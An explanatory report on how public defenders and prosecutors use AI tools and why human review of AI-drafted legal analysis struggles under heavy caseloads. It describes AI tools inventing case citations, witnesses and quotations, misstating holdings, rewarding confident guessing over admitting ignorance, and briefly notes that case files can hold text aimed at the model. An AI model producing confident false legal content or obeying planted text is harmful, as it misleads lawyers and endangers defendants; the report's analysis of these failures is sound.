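# Human review of AI-drafted legal analysis in public defence

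## Public defence and the errors that review is meant to catch

A public defender is a lawyer paid by the state to represent people who face criminal charges and cannot afford a lawyer. Some defenders and prosecutors now use artificial intelligence to summarise evidence, look up law and draft motions (written requests for a ruling from the judge). AI-drafted legal analysis is any summary, chronology, research answer, motion, argument or strategy suggestion that a language model produces for a case. The usual safeguard is professional validation, in which a qualified lawyer checks the output, accepts it and takes responsibility for it. How much the lawyer can catch depends on the work, how much time the lawyer has for it and the kinds of errors language models make.

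### The defender and the case

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives accused people the right to a defence lawyer, and since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) the states have had to provide one to anyone accused who cannot pay. *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* (Brink, Charles and colleagues, 2025), a study for California's state public defender, describes three ways of doing this: an office of salaried defenders, private lawyers who take appointments case by case, and contracts with lawyers or firms. England and Wales rely mostly on private solicitors and barristers paid through legal aid, while Chile, Colombia and Brazil have public defender institutions.

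The court or the public defender's office assigns a lawyer to each client, whereas a paying client can choose a lawyer and switch to another. Public defenders take nearly everyone who comes to them, except people whose interests conflict with another client's. They owe their clients the same duties of loyalty and confidentiality as private lawyers do, even though the government pays their salaries.

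Prosecutors decide which cases to bring and have the police to gather evidence. Brink and colleagues found that in California in 2022, public defender offices had 73% as many lawyers as the prosecutors' offices they faced. That figure understates the gap in one respect, because one prosecutor can pursue several people over the same crime, and each of them needs a separate defence lawyer.

A case usually starts with a police report. The prosecutor reads it and files charges, and a judge decides whether the accused waits for the outcome in jail or at home. The prosecution then hands over discovery, the evidence it must share, such as reports, body-camera video, recordings, laboratory results and phone data. The defender interviews the client, goes through this material, looks for witnesses, researches the law and files motions, for instance to exclude evidence that the police obtained unlawfully.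 The defender also negotiates with the prosecutor during this time, and the overwhelming majority of cases end by agreement, typically a guilty plea in return for a lesser charge or sentence. If the case goes to trial, the defender also questions witnesses and argues to the jury. Sentencing follows a guilty plea or a conviction at trial, and the client's history may support a lighter sentence.

Defenders use the police report to decide where to look in the recordings, so it influences their review throughout. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in American public defence, and heard that these reports can be incomplete and slanted. If a model summarises only the report, even an accurate summary will repeat the officer's version of events.

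### Caseloads

For decades, American public defence offices measured their caseloads against a 1973 standard that allowed one lawyer 150 felonies (serious crimes) or 400 misdemeanours (lesser ones) a year. The National Public Defense Workload Study replaced those numbers in 2023. Its researchers reviewed 17 earlier workload studies, then asked a panel of 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers how many hours adequate representation takes. Brink and colleagues reproduce the panel's answers.

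| Type of case | Hours per case | New cases per lawyer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Felony, life without parole possible | 286 | 7 |
| Felony, murder | 248 | 8 |
| Felony, serious sexual offence | 167 | 12 |
| Felony, other serious | 99 | 21 |
| Felony, middle | 57 | 36 |
| Felony, low | 35 | 59 |
| Drink- or drug-driving, serious | 33 | 63 |
| Drink- or drug-driving, minor | 19 | 109 |
| Misdemeanour, serious | 22.3 | 93 |
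| Misdemeanour, minor | 13.8 | 150 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 |

The last column assumes that the lawyer takes only that one type of case and works 2,080 hours a year, which is 52 forty-hour weeks with no holiday, training or paperwork. The limits are therefore higher than a normal working year would allow, which favours the employer. However, the hours per case are defence lawyers' considered judgement of what their own work requires, and nobody has derived them from clients' results.

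Actual loads can be several times higher. Arnold Ventures (2023), a philanthropy that funded the study, reported 2022 caseloads of 350 felonies per lawyer in one Missouri county and more than 300 in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. Even if all 350 were of the lowest grade, they would require 12,250 hours, or nearly six years' work for one lawyer. A misdemeanour lawyer in California told Brink and colleagues about receiving some 2,000 new cases in ten months, which leaves less than an hour for each. A chief defender in the state calculated that a year's body-camera footage came to 620 hours per lawyer, or more than fifteen weeks of full-time viewing.

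The shortage has not eased much since. Pennsylvania's 850 public defenders receive enough cases in a typical year to need 1,200 lawyers, according to a study reported in *With fewer public defenders, indigent defendants pay the price in Pennsylvania* (Montgomery, 2026). In December 2026, the Los Angeles County Public Defender announced that it would turn away potentially hundreds of people with low-level charges in Long Beach over three months (Chien, 2026, *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases*). Oregon is a partial exception. It had more than 4,000 defendants without a lawyer in April 2025, but the governor says the number waiting has fallen 66% over the past year (Merison, 2026, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*).

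Washington State has gone furthest in writing the new caseload calculations into its rules. From January 2026, its Supreme Court limits a defender to 47 felony or 120 misdemeanour credits a year, with ten years to comply, according to Washington State Bar News' *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (2026). These limits match the result of dividing the 1,650 hours a year that the state bar thinks a lawyer can spend on cases by the national hours per case for the lowest felonies and misdemeanours.

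These numbers explain much of the appeal of software that reads and drafts. They also affect the human review that is supposed to follow, because it takes up the same scarce hours. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that people short of time would be tempted to take AI output at face value.

### How a language model comes to write a false sentence

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right token more likely. When a lawyer types in a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not check the finished sentence against law reports. Developers can add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so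 that the tool finds passages in a chosen collection and writes from them, but it still produces the text one token at a time.

The program learns form much more easily than particular facts. An American case citation has two party names, a volume, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page and a year, and the training text contains a vast number of examples of this pattern. A particular Missouri court's holding may appear in that text once or never. The program can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. This is a hallucination, which is output stated as fact that has no basis in the sources.

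*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition a mathematical form. Suppose a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, is classified as true or false using the probability the model assigns to each. The paper shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of classification mistakes, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are not badly off overall. Birthdays are the paper's example, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Legal citations plausibly behave similarly, since a point of law has a few real authorities and any number of believable fakes.

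Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But most of the tests on which developers compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with one chance in ten of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, and an honest blank is worth zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025)

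 adds a second pressure in the same direction: the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one.

It is not clear how far better training can reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes both a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input and evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The rate may well keep falling, but to the lawyer reading the draft, any false sentence that remains has the same tone and polish as the true ones around it.

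### What the check has to catch

Invented law is the failure that gets into the newspapers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. The precedent reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search. One tracker, cited by Cheong and colleagues, had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges.

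Such counts cover only the errors that courts noticed, and the cause is not always certain. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the passage. The court did not decide where the citations came from. It struck them out, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that the duty to verify applies with or without AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that another tracker listed the appeal as an AI incident anyway.

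Mischaracterised authority is harder to spot, because the case or statute is real but the draft misstates what it says. One defender gave Cheong and colleagues the example of asking a commercial legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may describe a split among the courts and cite a case that says nothing of the kind. Another defender asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial and got a decision in which an earlier mistrial was only background. A reviewer would have to read the case to catch either error, because confirming that it exists would not be enough.

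AI drafts can also get the facts wrong. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters story from September 2026, describes a private lawyer in New Mexico who gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of a murder trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". The resulting appeal brief contained invented police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt and imposed a $5,000 fine. Checking the legal citations would also have missed these errors; catching them required comparing the brief with the trial record.

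Reviewers cannot catch an omission by checking only what a draft says. Suppose a model summarises six hours of body-camera video and leaves out the two minutes in which an officer questions the client before reading the right to silence. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, a defender who relies on it will not file the motion to exclude the client's confession. To find the gap, the defender would have to go back to the recording, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

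Using AI can also expose a client's confidential information, even when the output is flawless. If a defender pastes a client's account of the night in question into a public chatbot, the account goes to a company's servers, where Cheong and colleagues warn that it may fall outside legal privilege and within reach of a subpoena or search warrant. Reviewing the chatbot's answer does not undo this disclosure.

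The other error is to let software decide strategy. A tool might recommend a quick guilty plea to a misdemeanour in Washington, D.C. One defender said clients there have almost no reason to accept such a plea, because the immediate penalties are minor and the record lasts. In any case, the client decides whether to plead guilty, on the lawyer's advice, and may care more about a job or a child than about the shortest expected sentence.

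Stammbach and Henderson (2026) argue in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* that invented law, inaccurate information and breached privilege are mostly problems of chatbots and other generative AI, and are a poor reason to reject AI as a whole. A search tool that returns an office's existing briefs is much less able to make things up. It can still miss the brief that matters, so the argument is most convincing for invented material and least convincing for omissions.

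### What an error costs the client

A company that distrusts its lawyers' work can hire others. Washington State Bar News says that clients with means would reject a lawyer who had only four or five hours for them, while poor clients are expected to put up with it. Poor clients may also be in jail while the case runs, and they often stand to lose their liberty rather than money.

American law also makes such errors hard to correct after a conviction. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for ineffective assistance, meaning representation so poor that it breaches the right to counsel. The convicted person must show that the lawyer's performance fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and judges start from a strong presumption that it did not. The person must also show prejudice, which is a reasonable probability that the result would have been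 different without the errors. The Court defined this as a probability "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome", and allowed judges to reject a claim for lack of prejudice without deciding whether the lawyer's performance was inadequate.

The case itself shows how demanding this is. The defendant had pleaded guilty to three murders, against advice, and the lawyer prepared for the sentencing hearing without seeking out character witnesses or requesting a psychiatric examination. Fourteen friends, neighbours and relatives later swore that they would have testified. The Court held that the lawyer's choices were reasonable and that the missing evidence would not have changed the death sentence.

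When a motion fails because a model invented its main authority, filing it unread looks like deficient performance under the test, but the client must still show a reasonable probability that a properly researched motion would have changed the result. If the error is an omission, the client must first discover that something was missing, perhaps from prison and perhaps years later. The New Mexico defendant was luckier because the justices caught the fabricated witnesses while the appeal was still pending, and a public defender took it over without anyone having to prove prejudice.

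## What defenders and prosecutors use AI tools for

In interviews by Cheong and colleagues, public defenders wanted AI's help with getting through evidence more than with drafting court filings, where most of the AI errors that reach the news occur. The interviews are one of the few detailed accounts of how public defenders use AI and how they would like to use it.

### The Princeton interviews

Between March 2025 and March 2026, the Princeton University team held 14 interviews with 17 people. Eight were federal or state public defenders, two were private lawyers who take federal appointments, one was an investigator in a federal office, and six were law professors (one of them retired) who had been defenders.

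The interviewers gave participants realistic cases to work through and then asked open questions. In one case, an officer in Bellevue, Washington, tries to stop a car with a broken tail light. The driver speeds up and pulls into a petrol station about five minutes later. The officer reports smelling marijuana, and the police search the car without a warrant. They find 50 grams of methamphetamine in 12 bags, a scale, $780 and a phone with messages that allegedly discuss drug deals. The driver says the drugs belong to a friend who borrowed the car that day. The body-camera sound cuts out at crucial moments of the search.

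The team had planned to ask mainly about legal research, but early interviewees explained that research was only part of the job. The team then widened its questions and sorted the work into five areas: evidence investigation, legal research and writing, client communication and support, courtroom representation, and defence strategy. Interviewees saw the most promise for AI in evidence investigation and the least in courtroom representation and defence strategy.

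| What interviewees reported | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Eager for AI help with discovery | 16 |
| Had not used AI for work | 10 (59%) |
| Found current output unhelpful or unreliable | 9 |
| Wanted AI to find key moments in recordings | 8 |
| Saw a use for AI in surveying large amounts of law | 8 |
| Would use AI to get their bearings in a new topic | 8 |
| Mentioned removing duplicates or piecing records together | 5 |
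| Used AI to reword or summarise material for clients, or were open to it | 4 |
| Worked in an office with a commercial AI tool for discovery | 3 |

All 17 interviewees had tried AI, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why ten kept it out of their work. They and their colleagues cited cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor output as reasons not to use it. One interviewee's office told its lawyers to avoid AI outside Lexis and Westlaw, the two big commercial legal databases. Another complained that training courses dwell on the pitfalls and offer little practical advice.

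These numbers are weak evidence about defenders in general. The team advertised widely and wrote to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied. Princeton does not allow payments to government employees, and many defender offices do not let staff accept them, so only appointed lawyers and professors could receive the $50 fee. Several office managers supported the research, but only one federal office arranged interviews. The most overloaded defenders were probably the least likely to take part, and professors made up more than a third of the participants.

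New interviews had stopped changing the team's categories by about the tenth participant, which is a fair reason to trust the list of tasks but not the percentages. Even in a random sample of 17, a result of 59% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to about four-fifths. The interviews also record opinions, not test results, and a complaint from spring 2025 may concern a product its maker has since replaced.

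### Recordings

A lawyer uploads body-camera video, a police interview or a jail call, and the software returns a timestamped transcript. The lawyer can search it for a word or ask for a particular moment, such as when the officer reads the Miranda rights (the warning about the rights to silence and a lawyer). The software returns a timestamp, and the lawyer plays the recording from there. In the Bellevue case, a defender might look for the first mention of marijuana, because the officer relies on its smell to justify the search.

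Some interviewees would be satisfied with a transcript alone. "I read a lot faster than I can hear," one state defender told Cheong and colleagues. Another interviewee described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, probably 10 of them unrelated to the crime. The state defender, whose office already has a commercial tool, said it saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward.

Interviewees said they would check a transcript by searching for key words and playing the recording at each match. This catches key words that the software inserted by mistake but misses those it failed to transcribe, because the search finds no match for them. According to the paper, bias in language models could also distort transcripts of jail calls in African American English.

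Three interviewees said they would still watch the recordings themselves, especially as a case progressed. Doing so largely solves the problem of checking the AI's work but uses up most of the time saved. The paper acknowledges this, noting that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether AI flagged the right events in 200 hours of video is an entirely different burden.

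Prosecutors also use AI to review video evidence. KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (October 2026) describes the practice in District Attorney Sim Gill's office in Utah. Gill explained that if five officers attend a 45-minute call, their cameras produce nearly four hours of video. The software makes searchable transcripts and points prosecutors to passages that may matter, which they then watch. The article reports Gill's description of this practice but gives no measurement of the hours saved or the passages missed.

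A missed passage may well hurt the defence more often than the prosecution. A prosecutor can learn from the police report which moments support the charge, and so knows what to search for. A defender often needs something the report left out, and cannot search for it without suspecting that it exists.

Several companies sell these tools to defenders. *JusticeText* (Sonday, 2025) describes one that handles body-camera footage, interrogations and jail calls, and says it saves lawyers time and increases accuracy. Confirming the gain in accuracy would require comparing the tool's users with lawyers who watched all the footage. Reduct's *AI Tools for Public Defenders in 2026* describes a competitor that serves only the defence. It summarises long recordings by topic or time, cuts clips for court and marks where people are speaking so that the lawyer can skip the silence. That is convenient in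 most cases, but in the Bellevue case the lawyer would skip the gaps in the sound that the defence wants to ask about.

### Case files and chronologies

Lawyers give the tool police reports, laboratory results, bank records and other documents, and use the file summary it returns to decide which to read in full. One interviewee had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates, and a lawyer needs some way to choose in a case that size.

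A chronology draws on the same material but puts the events in order of date and time. The lawyer then checks each entry against its source and looks for conflicts between accounts, which a tidy chronology can hide. Suppose the Bellevue officer's report places the smell of marijuana before the search, but on the video the officer first mentions it afterwards. If a model merges the two accounts into one sequence, it removes the best point in the defendant's favour.

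The Los Angeles County Public Defender's Office uses software to sort documents and extract information from them. AWS's *Los Angeles County Public Defender's Office*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the office has more than 700 lawyers, represents over 100,000 clients a year and receives documents from 99 police agencies. StateScoop's *L.A. County's public defender uses AI to improve client management* described the system at its launch in July 2023, before most of the language-model products now on sale existed. Staff scan the paper files, and the software picks out the useful pages and extracts details such as charges, maximum sentences and witnesses. Staff check the results on screen, and the details go into the client's record. Lawyers also get alerts about new filings from the police, the courts and the prosecution.

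Amazon, the supplier, said at the time that it expected the system to cut manual data entry by up to 85%. That forecast doesn't cover how often the software gets a charge wrong or misses a witness. The office's chief information officer, Mohammed Al Rawi, gave StateScoop an example of how the system helped a client. A defender received an alert about a probation violation and called the client, who got a progress report from the probation officer and went to court, and so avoided arrest. Results like this matter, but this is a single case, told by the official who had proposed using AI.

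In neighbouring Ventura County, the public defender and the district attorney both use AI and see benefits and drawbacks in it, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026).

Prosecutors also use AI to remove information from files. California requires them to make charging decisions without knowing the race of the people involved, and in Contra Costa County, software redacts the case documents before prosecutors make those decisions. AWS says the software processes 17,000 cases a year, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software misses a detail that reveals someone's race.

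### Links between cases in Chile

Chile's prosecution service uses an AI system, Fiscal HeredIA, to search old cases for suspects in new ones. Researchers at Chile's Complex Engineering Systems Institute (ISCI) developed it with the prosecution service and a company that runs a neighbourhood-safety app. ISCI's *Supporting the Chilean Prosecutor's Office with Artificial Intelligence* explains how it works.

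One model uses 15 years of prosecution data on property crime to build a network linking people who have committed at least one crime together. A second model, similar to the one behind ChatGPT, reads victims' statements to the police and picks out the time, the place, the kind of violence and the goods stolen. The system combines the two to suggest "people of interest" who are connected to a known suspect and whose past crimes resemble the new one. It gives prosecutors leads, which they must validate before using in a case, but it does not draft legal arguments.

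More than 240 prosecutors use the system, according to *Chile* (2026), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The published evidence that it works is anecdotal. In one test on a real case, the developers gave it one accused person and asked for the two accomplices. It returned three possible suspects, two of whom were already on the run. ISCI also credits it with helping to link three carjackers, who had livestreamed their crimes, to eight other carjackings. ISCI does not report how often the system points to someone who had nothing to do with the crime, which is the error a defender would most want to know about. The test suggests that this happens, since the system returned three suspects when there were only two accomplices.

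Carla Vairetti, one of the developers, said in September 2026 that the tool speeds up analysis and in no way replaces prosecutors' judgement (Cooperativa, *Fiscal HeredIA, la plataforma que ayuda al Ministerio Público*, 2026). But the tool affects whom prosecutors look at before they exercise that judgement. It can only suggest people already in the records, so it is more likely to suggest someone with an old conviction and friends involved in crime than a first offender.

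### Research answers

To research a legal question, a lawyer types it in ordinary words, such as whether police in Washington may search a car without a warrant because it smells of marijuana. The tool returns a few paragraphs with citations, or a ranked list of cases. The lawyer then has to read the cases.

AI tools appeal to defenders as a way to do research. An experienced research lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that 95% of the cases from a conventional keyword search are bad. Another interviewee wanted to ask how every state treats a particular insanity defence, to argue that their own state was out of line with the others. Defenders also need to learn some science quickly when a case depends on it, and one had used ChatGPT to find academic articles.

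Complaints from the nine who were unhappy with AI output included tools mischaracterising authorities and returning cases that matched on the surface but missed the legal issue. One state defender found the analysis superficial because it dealt with what the words meant but not with how the facts affected the weight of the evidence. A private lawyer was more forgiving of ChatGPT, which at first gave the wrong section of Washington's state code but, with some "babysitting", produced the right answer fairly quickly. Correcting the tool this way works for a statute, which the lawyer can look up in a minute, but works less well for a question about how courts have treated a certain set of facts, where the lawyer may not recognise a wrong answer.

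Gill told KSL that Salt Lake County's prosecutors use research tools in closed systems and must read the sources themselves. New Jersey's public defender has a tool for searching the office's own collected knowledge.

### Motions, letters and preparation for court

To draft a motion, a model needs the facts, the relevant law and preferably an earlier motion to imitate. The draft it returns looks finished, but the lawyer should still check every fact against the record and every citation against its source, and rewrite what is weak before signing.

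Few of the Princeton interviewees worked this way. They usually started from templates or old motions that circulate in their offices. These save much of the typing, and a colleague has at least used them before. A few interviewees had tried using AI to make templates or edit drafts, but they still did most of the writing. One retired professor recommended asking ChatGPT to edit a brief for clarity and concision. This is safer than asking it for the argument, although an edit that drops a "not" or an "allegedly" can also do damage.

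Gill said the Salt Lake County office does not use AI to write motions or make substantive legal decisions. But the district attorney's office in Nevada County, California, acknowledged in a statement carried by YubaNet that one of its prosecutors had used AI to prepare a filing that contained inaccurate citations.

Defenders also use AI tools to simplify letters to clients, a more modest use and perhaps a better one. A defender might write an explanation of the grand jury and ask the model to simplify it to an eleven-year-old's reading level. The result should still tell the client that they may testify and that the lawyer advises against it. The defender already knows the law and can check the letter by reading it once. Nearly all the interviewees insisted that a person must still talk with the client, and one said that clients do not want to tell a computer their "deepest, darkest secrets".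 Some clients now bring advice from ChatGPT to the meeting, and the defender has to talk them out of following it.

Interviewees saw little role for AI in the courtroom. It might help beforehand by summarising a witness's earlier testimony or drafting an opening statement. But a lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to check a suggestion, so a tool used during the hearing would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Some courts also ban recordings or electronic devices.

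### Defence strategy

A strategy tool would take the client's account, the discovery and any plea offer, and return a list of options with the arguments for and against each. In the Bellevue case, it might suggest a motion to exclude the drugs, a defence that blames the friend, or a plea deal centred on treatment, since the driver had recently tried to enter a drug programme. The lawyer would discuss the options with the client. One interviewee imagined using AI to lay out pros and cons like this, and another wanted it to find weaknesses in the prosecution's case before negotiations.

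These were ideas for the future. Cheong and colleagues report no office that lets a tool draft defence strategy, so there are no conditions of use to examine. Reduct, which has a commercial interest in promising more, says its product offers no legal judgement.

Most of the objections were about knowledge the model lacks. A defender in Atlantic County, New Jersey, knows the local judges and prosecutors. Another works out a strategy by arguing it through with five colleagues in their offices. One former defender claimed to have more experience than ChatGPT in representing clients. It is uncertain how well these objections will hold up, because nobody in the study compared a model's suggestions with a lawyer's, and an office could give a model notes on local judges.

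The client's wishes raise a stronger objection, because a better model would not remove it. The Bellevue driver may refuse to blame the friend, however likely that defence is to succeed. Confidentiality also matters, since the defence plan is among the most sensitive information in the file.

Two interviewees thought AI might have helped them with strategy early in their careers, before they had experience to draw on. New lawyers have the most to gain from a list of options, but they are also the least able to review it for bad options or notice that the best one is missing.

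### The assistants planned for the Crown Court

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, faces record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the government announced that it would develop "AI legal assistants" to help reduce the delays.

Reports differ on who will use the AI assistants. The government's press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), says they will support legal professionals and staff with routine casework, including research and case analysis. It also describes a separate tool that will help judges find cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. Scottish Legal News' *England*, published the same day, says judges will receive the assistants too, as "digital paralegals" that summarise documents,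 research precedents and manage case files. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) lists judges, legal professionals and court staff as users. It seems safest to conclude that lawyers and court staff will use the assistants, that judges probably will too, and that AI will play no part in judicial decisions.

The announcement does not specify whether "legal professionals" includes the private solicitors and barristers who do most of the defence work. If only prosecutors and court lawyers get the assistants, the scheme will speed up preparation for the prosecution but not for the defence.

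There are no results yet, because the assistants did not exist when ministers announced them. The government plans to try them in controlled conditions first. Ministers believe they could save thousands of hours of preparation, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants a thorough evaluation of the pilot. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports a review which found that the justice system measures AI only by its operational efficiency, and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. If evaluators counted only the hours saved, they could judge the assistants a success even if the defence had missed more.

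### Money, data and access on each side

California's public defender offices have fewer lawyers than the prosecutors' offices they face, and may also have much less money. JusticeText, which sells to defenders and benefits from the comparison, puts the funding gap at more than $1 billion statewide in a customer story about the Santa Cruz County Public Defender's Office. That total overstates the gap in any one case, because prosecutors also handle defendants who have private lawyers and review cases that never lead to charges. Prosecutors also have more kinds of help. The Ventura County District Attorney's Office has about 300 employees, including its own investigators and victim advocates.

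Defenders can find it difficult to buy software. One state defender told Cheong and colleagues that the county has to approve every expense, which is slow and uncertain. Private lawyers who take appointed cases may have no software budget at all. One could not afford Westlaw and relied on Fastcase, a database that comes free with Washington state bar membership. Prosecutors may get AI with less effort. Justice Speakers Institute's *Hardwiring Justice* notes that it often arrives inside software they already have. Some defenders get help from suppliers. The Legal Aid Society of Westchester County, in New York, built an AI case-management system with Amazon's support, according to AWS's *Legal Aid Society of Westchester County transforms criminal defense*. Such help can also make an office dependent on the supplier. Cheong and colleagues worry that paying for expensive AI services on top of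 expensive legal databases will leave defenders further behind.

The difference in data between prosecutors and defenders may be harder to fix than the difference in money. HeredIA works because a prosecution service holds records on every accused person it has dealt with, whereas a defender receives the evidence about one client at a time. The Blavatnik School of Government's profile of Chile lists no comparable system for public defenders, and its example under the heading of defence is of victims' lawyers using AI to organise evidence against police commanders. Large defender offices have their own records, including the 160 million that Los Angeles moved into its new system, but these can only show what the office knows about a client or a witness, not what the police know about everyone else.

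Prosecutors can also restrict how defenders use evidence. A federal defender and an investigator told Cheong and colleagues that prosecutors will hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify informants, only if the defence agrees not to share them outside the office or put them into AI systems, even for transcription. A defender who accepts must review the unredacted files by hand, while the prosecutor can run the same files through its own software unless the agreement binds both sides.

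## Limits on the sources a tool may consult

An office can try to prevent invented law by limiting the sources its AI tool can search. This source restriction can range from allowing the open web to allowing only the papers in one client's case. Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for text before they write. A restriction controls what the search can find, but the search can still pick the wrong passage, and the model can still misstate what a passage says.

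### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document in the collection into passages, often about a paragraph long, because a whole brief covers too many subjects to match against one question. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so two passages about consent to a car search get similar vectors even if they use different words.

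When a lawyer types in a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software ranks the passages by this score and keeps the top few. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and puts the passages in a better order.

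The software then adds the top passages to the language model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. The model can take a date or a holding from the passages instead of relying on what it retained from training. But the basic method doesn't ensure that a sentence agrees with the passage it cites.

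Language models make fewer citation errors when they are given the relevant law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every law and precedent that language models mentioned in their exam essays. The models had invented or misquoted 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws. Criminal procedure had the highest error rate of any subject, at 41.4%. The error rate fell for every model when the prompt included the relevant law.

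Engineers measure the search step by its recall at k. For one question, this is the share of the collection's relevant passages that appear among the first k results. If the collection has four relevant passages and one is among the first five results, recall at 5 is 25%. The system's score is the average over the test questions. All relevant passages count equally, so missing the one that reports a change in the law lowers the score no more than missing one that repeats a familiar rule.

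### A traffic stop and an overruled case

Suppose police in California stop a client for a broken tail light. The client has no driving licence to show, so an officer searches the car for one and finds drugs. The defender is considering a motion to suppress, which would exclude the drugs as evidence, and asks an AI research tool whether police may search a car for a driver's identification.

In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed limited searches of this kind in *In re Arturo D.*, but it overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* in 2019. A complete database holds both cases and the decisions that followed *Arturo D.* in the 17 years between them.

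The search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a 2010 opinion about a driver without a licence may resemble it more closely than *Lopez* does. If older opinions fill all the top places, the language model never receives *Lopez*. It could then summarise its sources accurately and still give the defender the wrong law.

The search might instead find *Lopez* but return the wrong part of it. The opinion describes the old rule before rejecting it, and the software may have split the description and the rejection into separate passages. A model that receives only the description may state the old rule and cite the case that abolished it. Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's legal research tool, made this error when Magesh and colleagues tested it in 2024. It answered that police could search places where the driver might have hidden a wallet, presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited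 *Lopez*. The researchers could not see which passages the model had received, so bad splitting is only one possible cause.

*Lopez* is a real case and still good law, so a lawyer who checked only those two things would find no problem. A defender who trusted the answer would conclude that the search was lawful and file no motion. No judge or opposing lawyer would then have reason to examine the research, and the client might plead guilty on evidence that a court would have excluded.

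Filtering out overruled cases can make errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found that Westlaw's tool gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. If so, the filter left the overruled rule in the answer but removed the citation that would have alerted the lawyer.

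### From the open web to search alone

The loosest design lets the tool search the open web. It can find a decision from last week, which would not be in a model's training data. But the web also contains law from other states, outdated summaries and text that other AI systems have made up. The fake precedent in the English High Court reportedly came from an internet search.

A licensed legal database such as Lexis or Westlaw contains real cases, and its publisher marks those that later courts have overruled. If the software accepts only citations that match a document in the database, it should rarely cite wholly fictitious cases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but now promises only to reduce hallucinations. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), one American lawyer quoted the earlier promise to a court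 when explaining why they had relied on Lexis+ AI, and was later fined $3,500.

Even with this restriction and access to the correct text, a tool can misstate legal authority, as the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows. The defendant, who had a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing a sentence increase for leading others in drug dealing. The lawyer's office uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, which drafted the opening brief. The brief cited genuine sources, but three of its quotations appeared in none of them. It also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

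Restricting the tool to the office's own briefs keeps out most law from other states and favours arguments that colleagues have already used. It does little to stop the tool from misreading those briefs, and it adds the risk that they are out of date.

A tool that uses only the documents of one case is suited to summaries and chronologies. The restriction helps keep out facts from other cases, but it also limits the tool to whatever law the file contains. The tool can still leave out an important passage or invent facts, as ChatGPT did with the New Mexico trial transcript. Case documents can also contain text aimed at the model. Brazil's judicial council, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, has issued guidance on this risk to the country's courts in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026).

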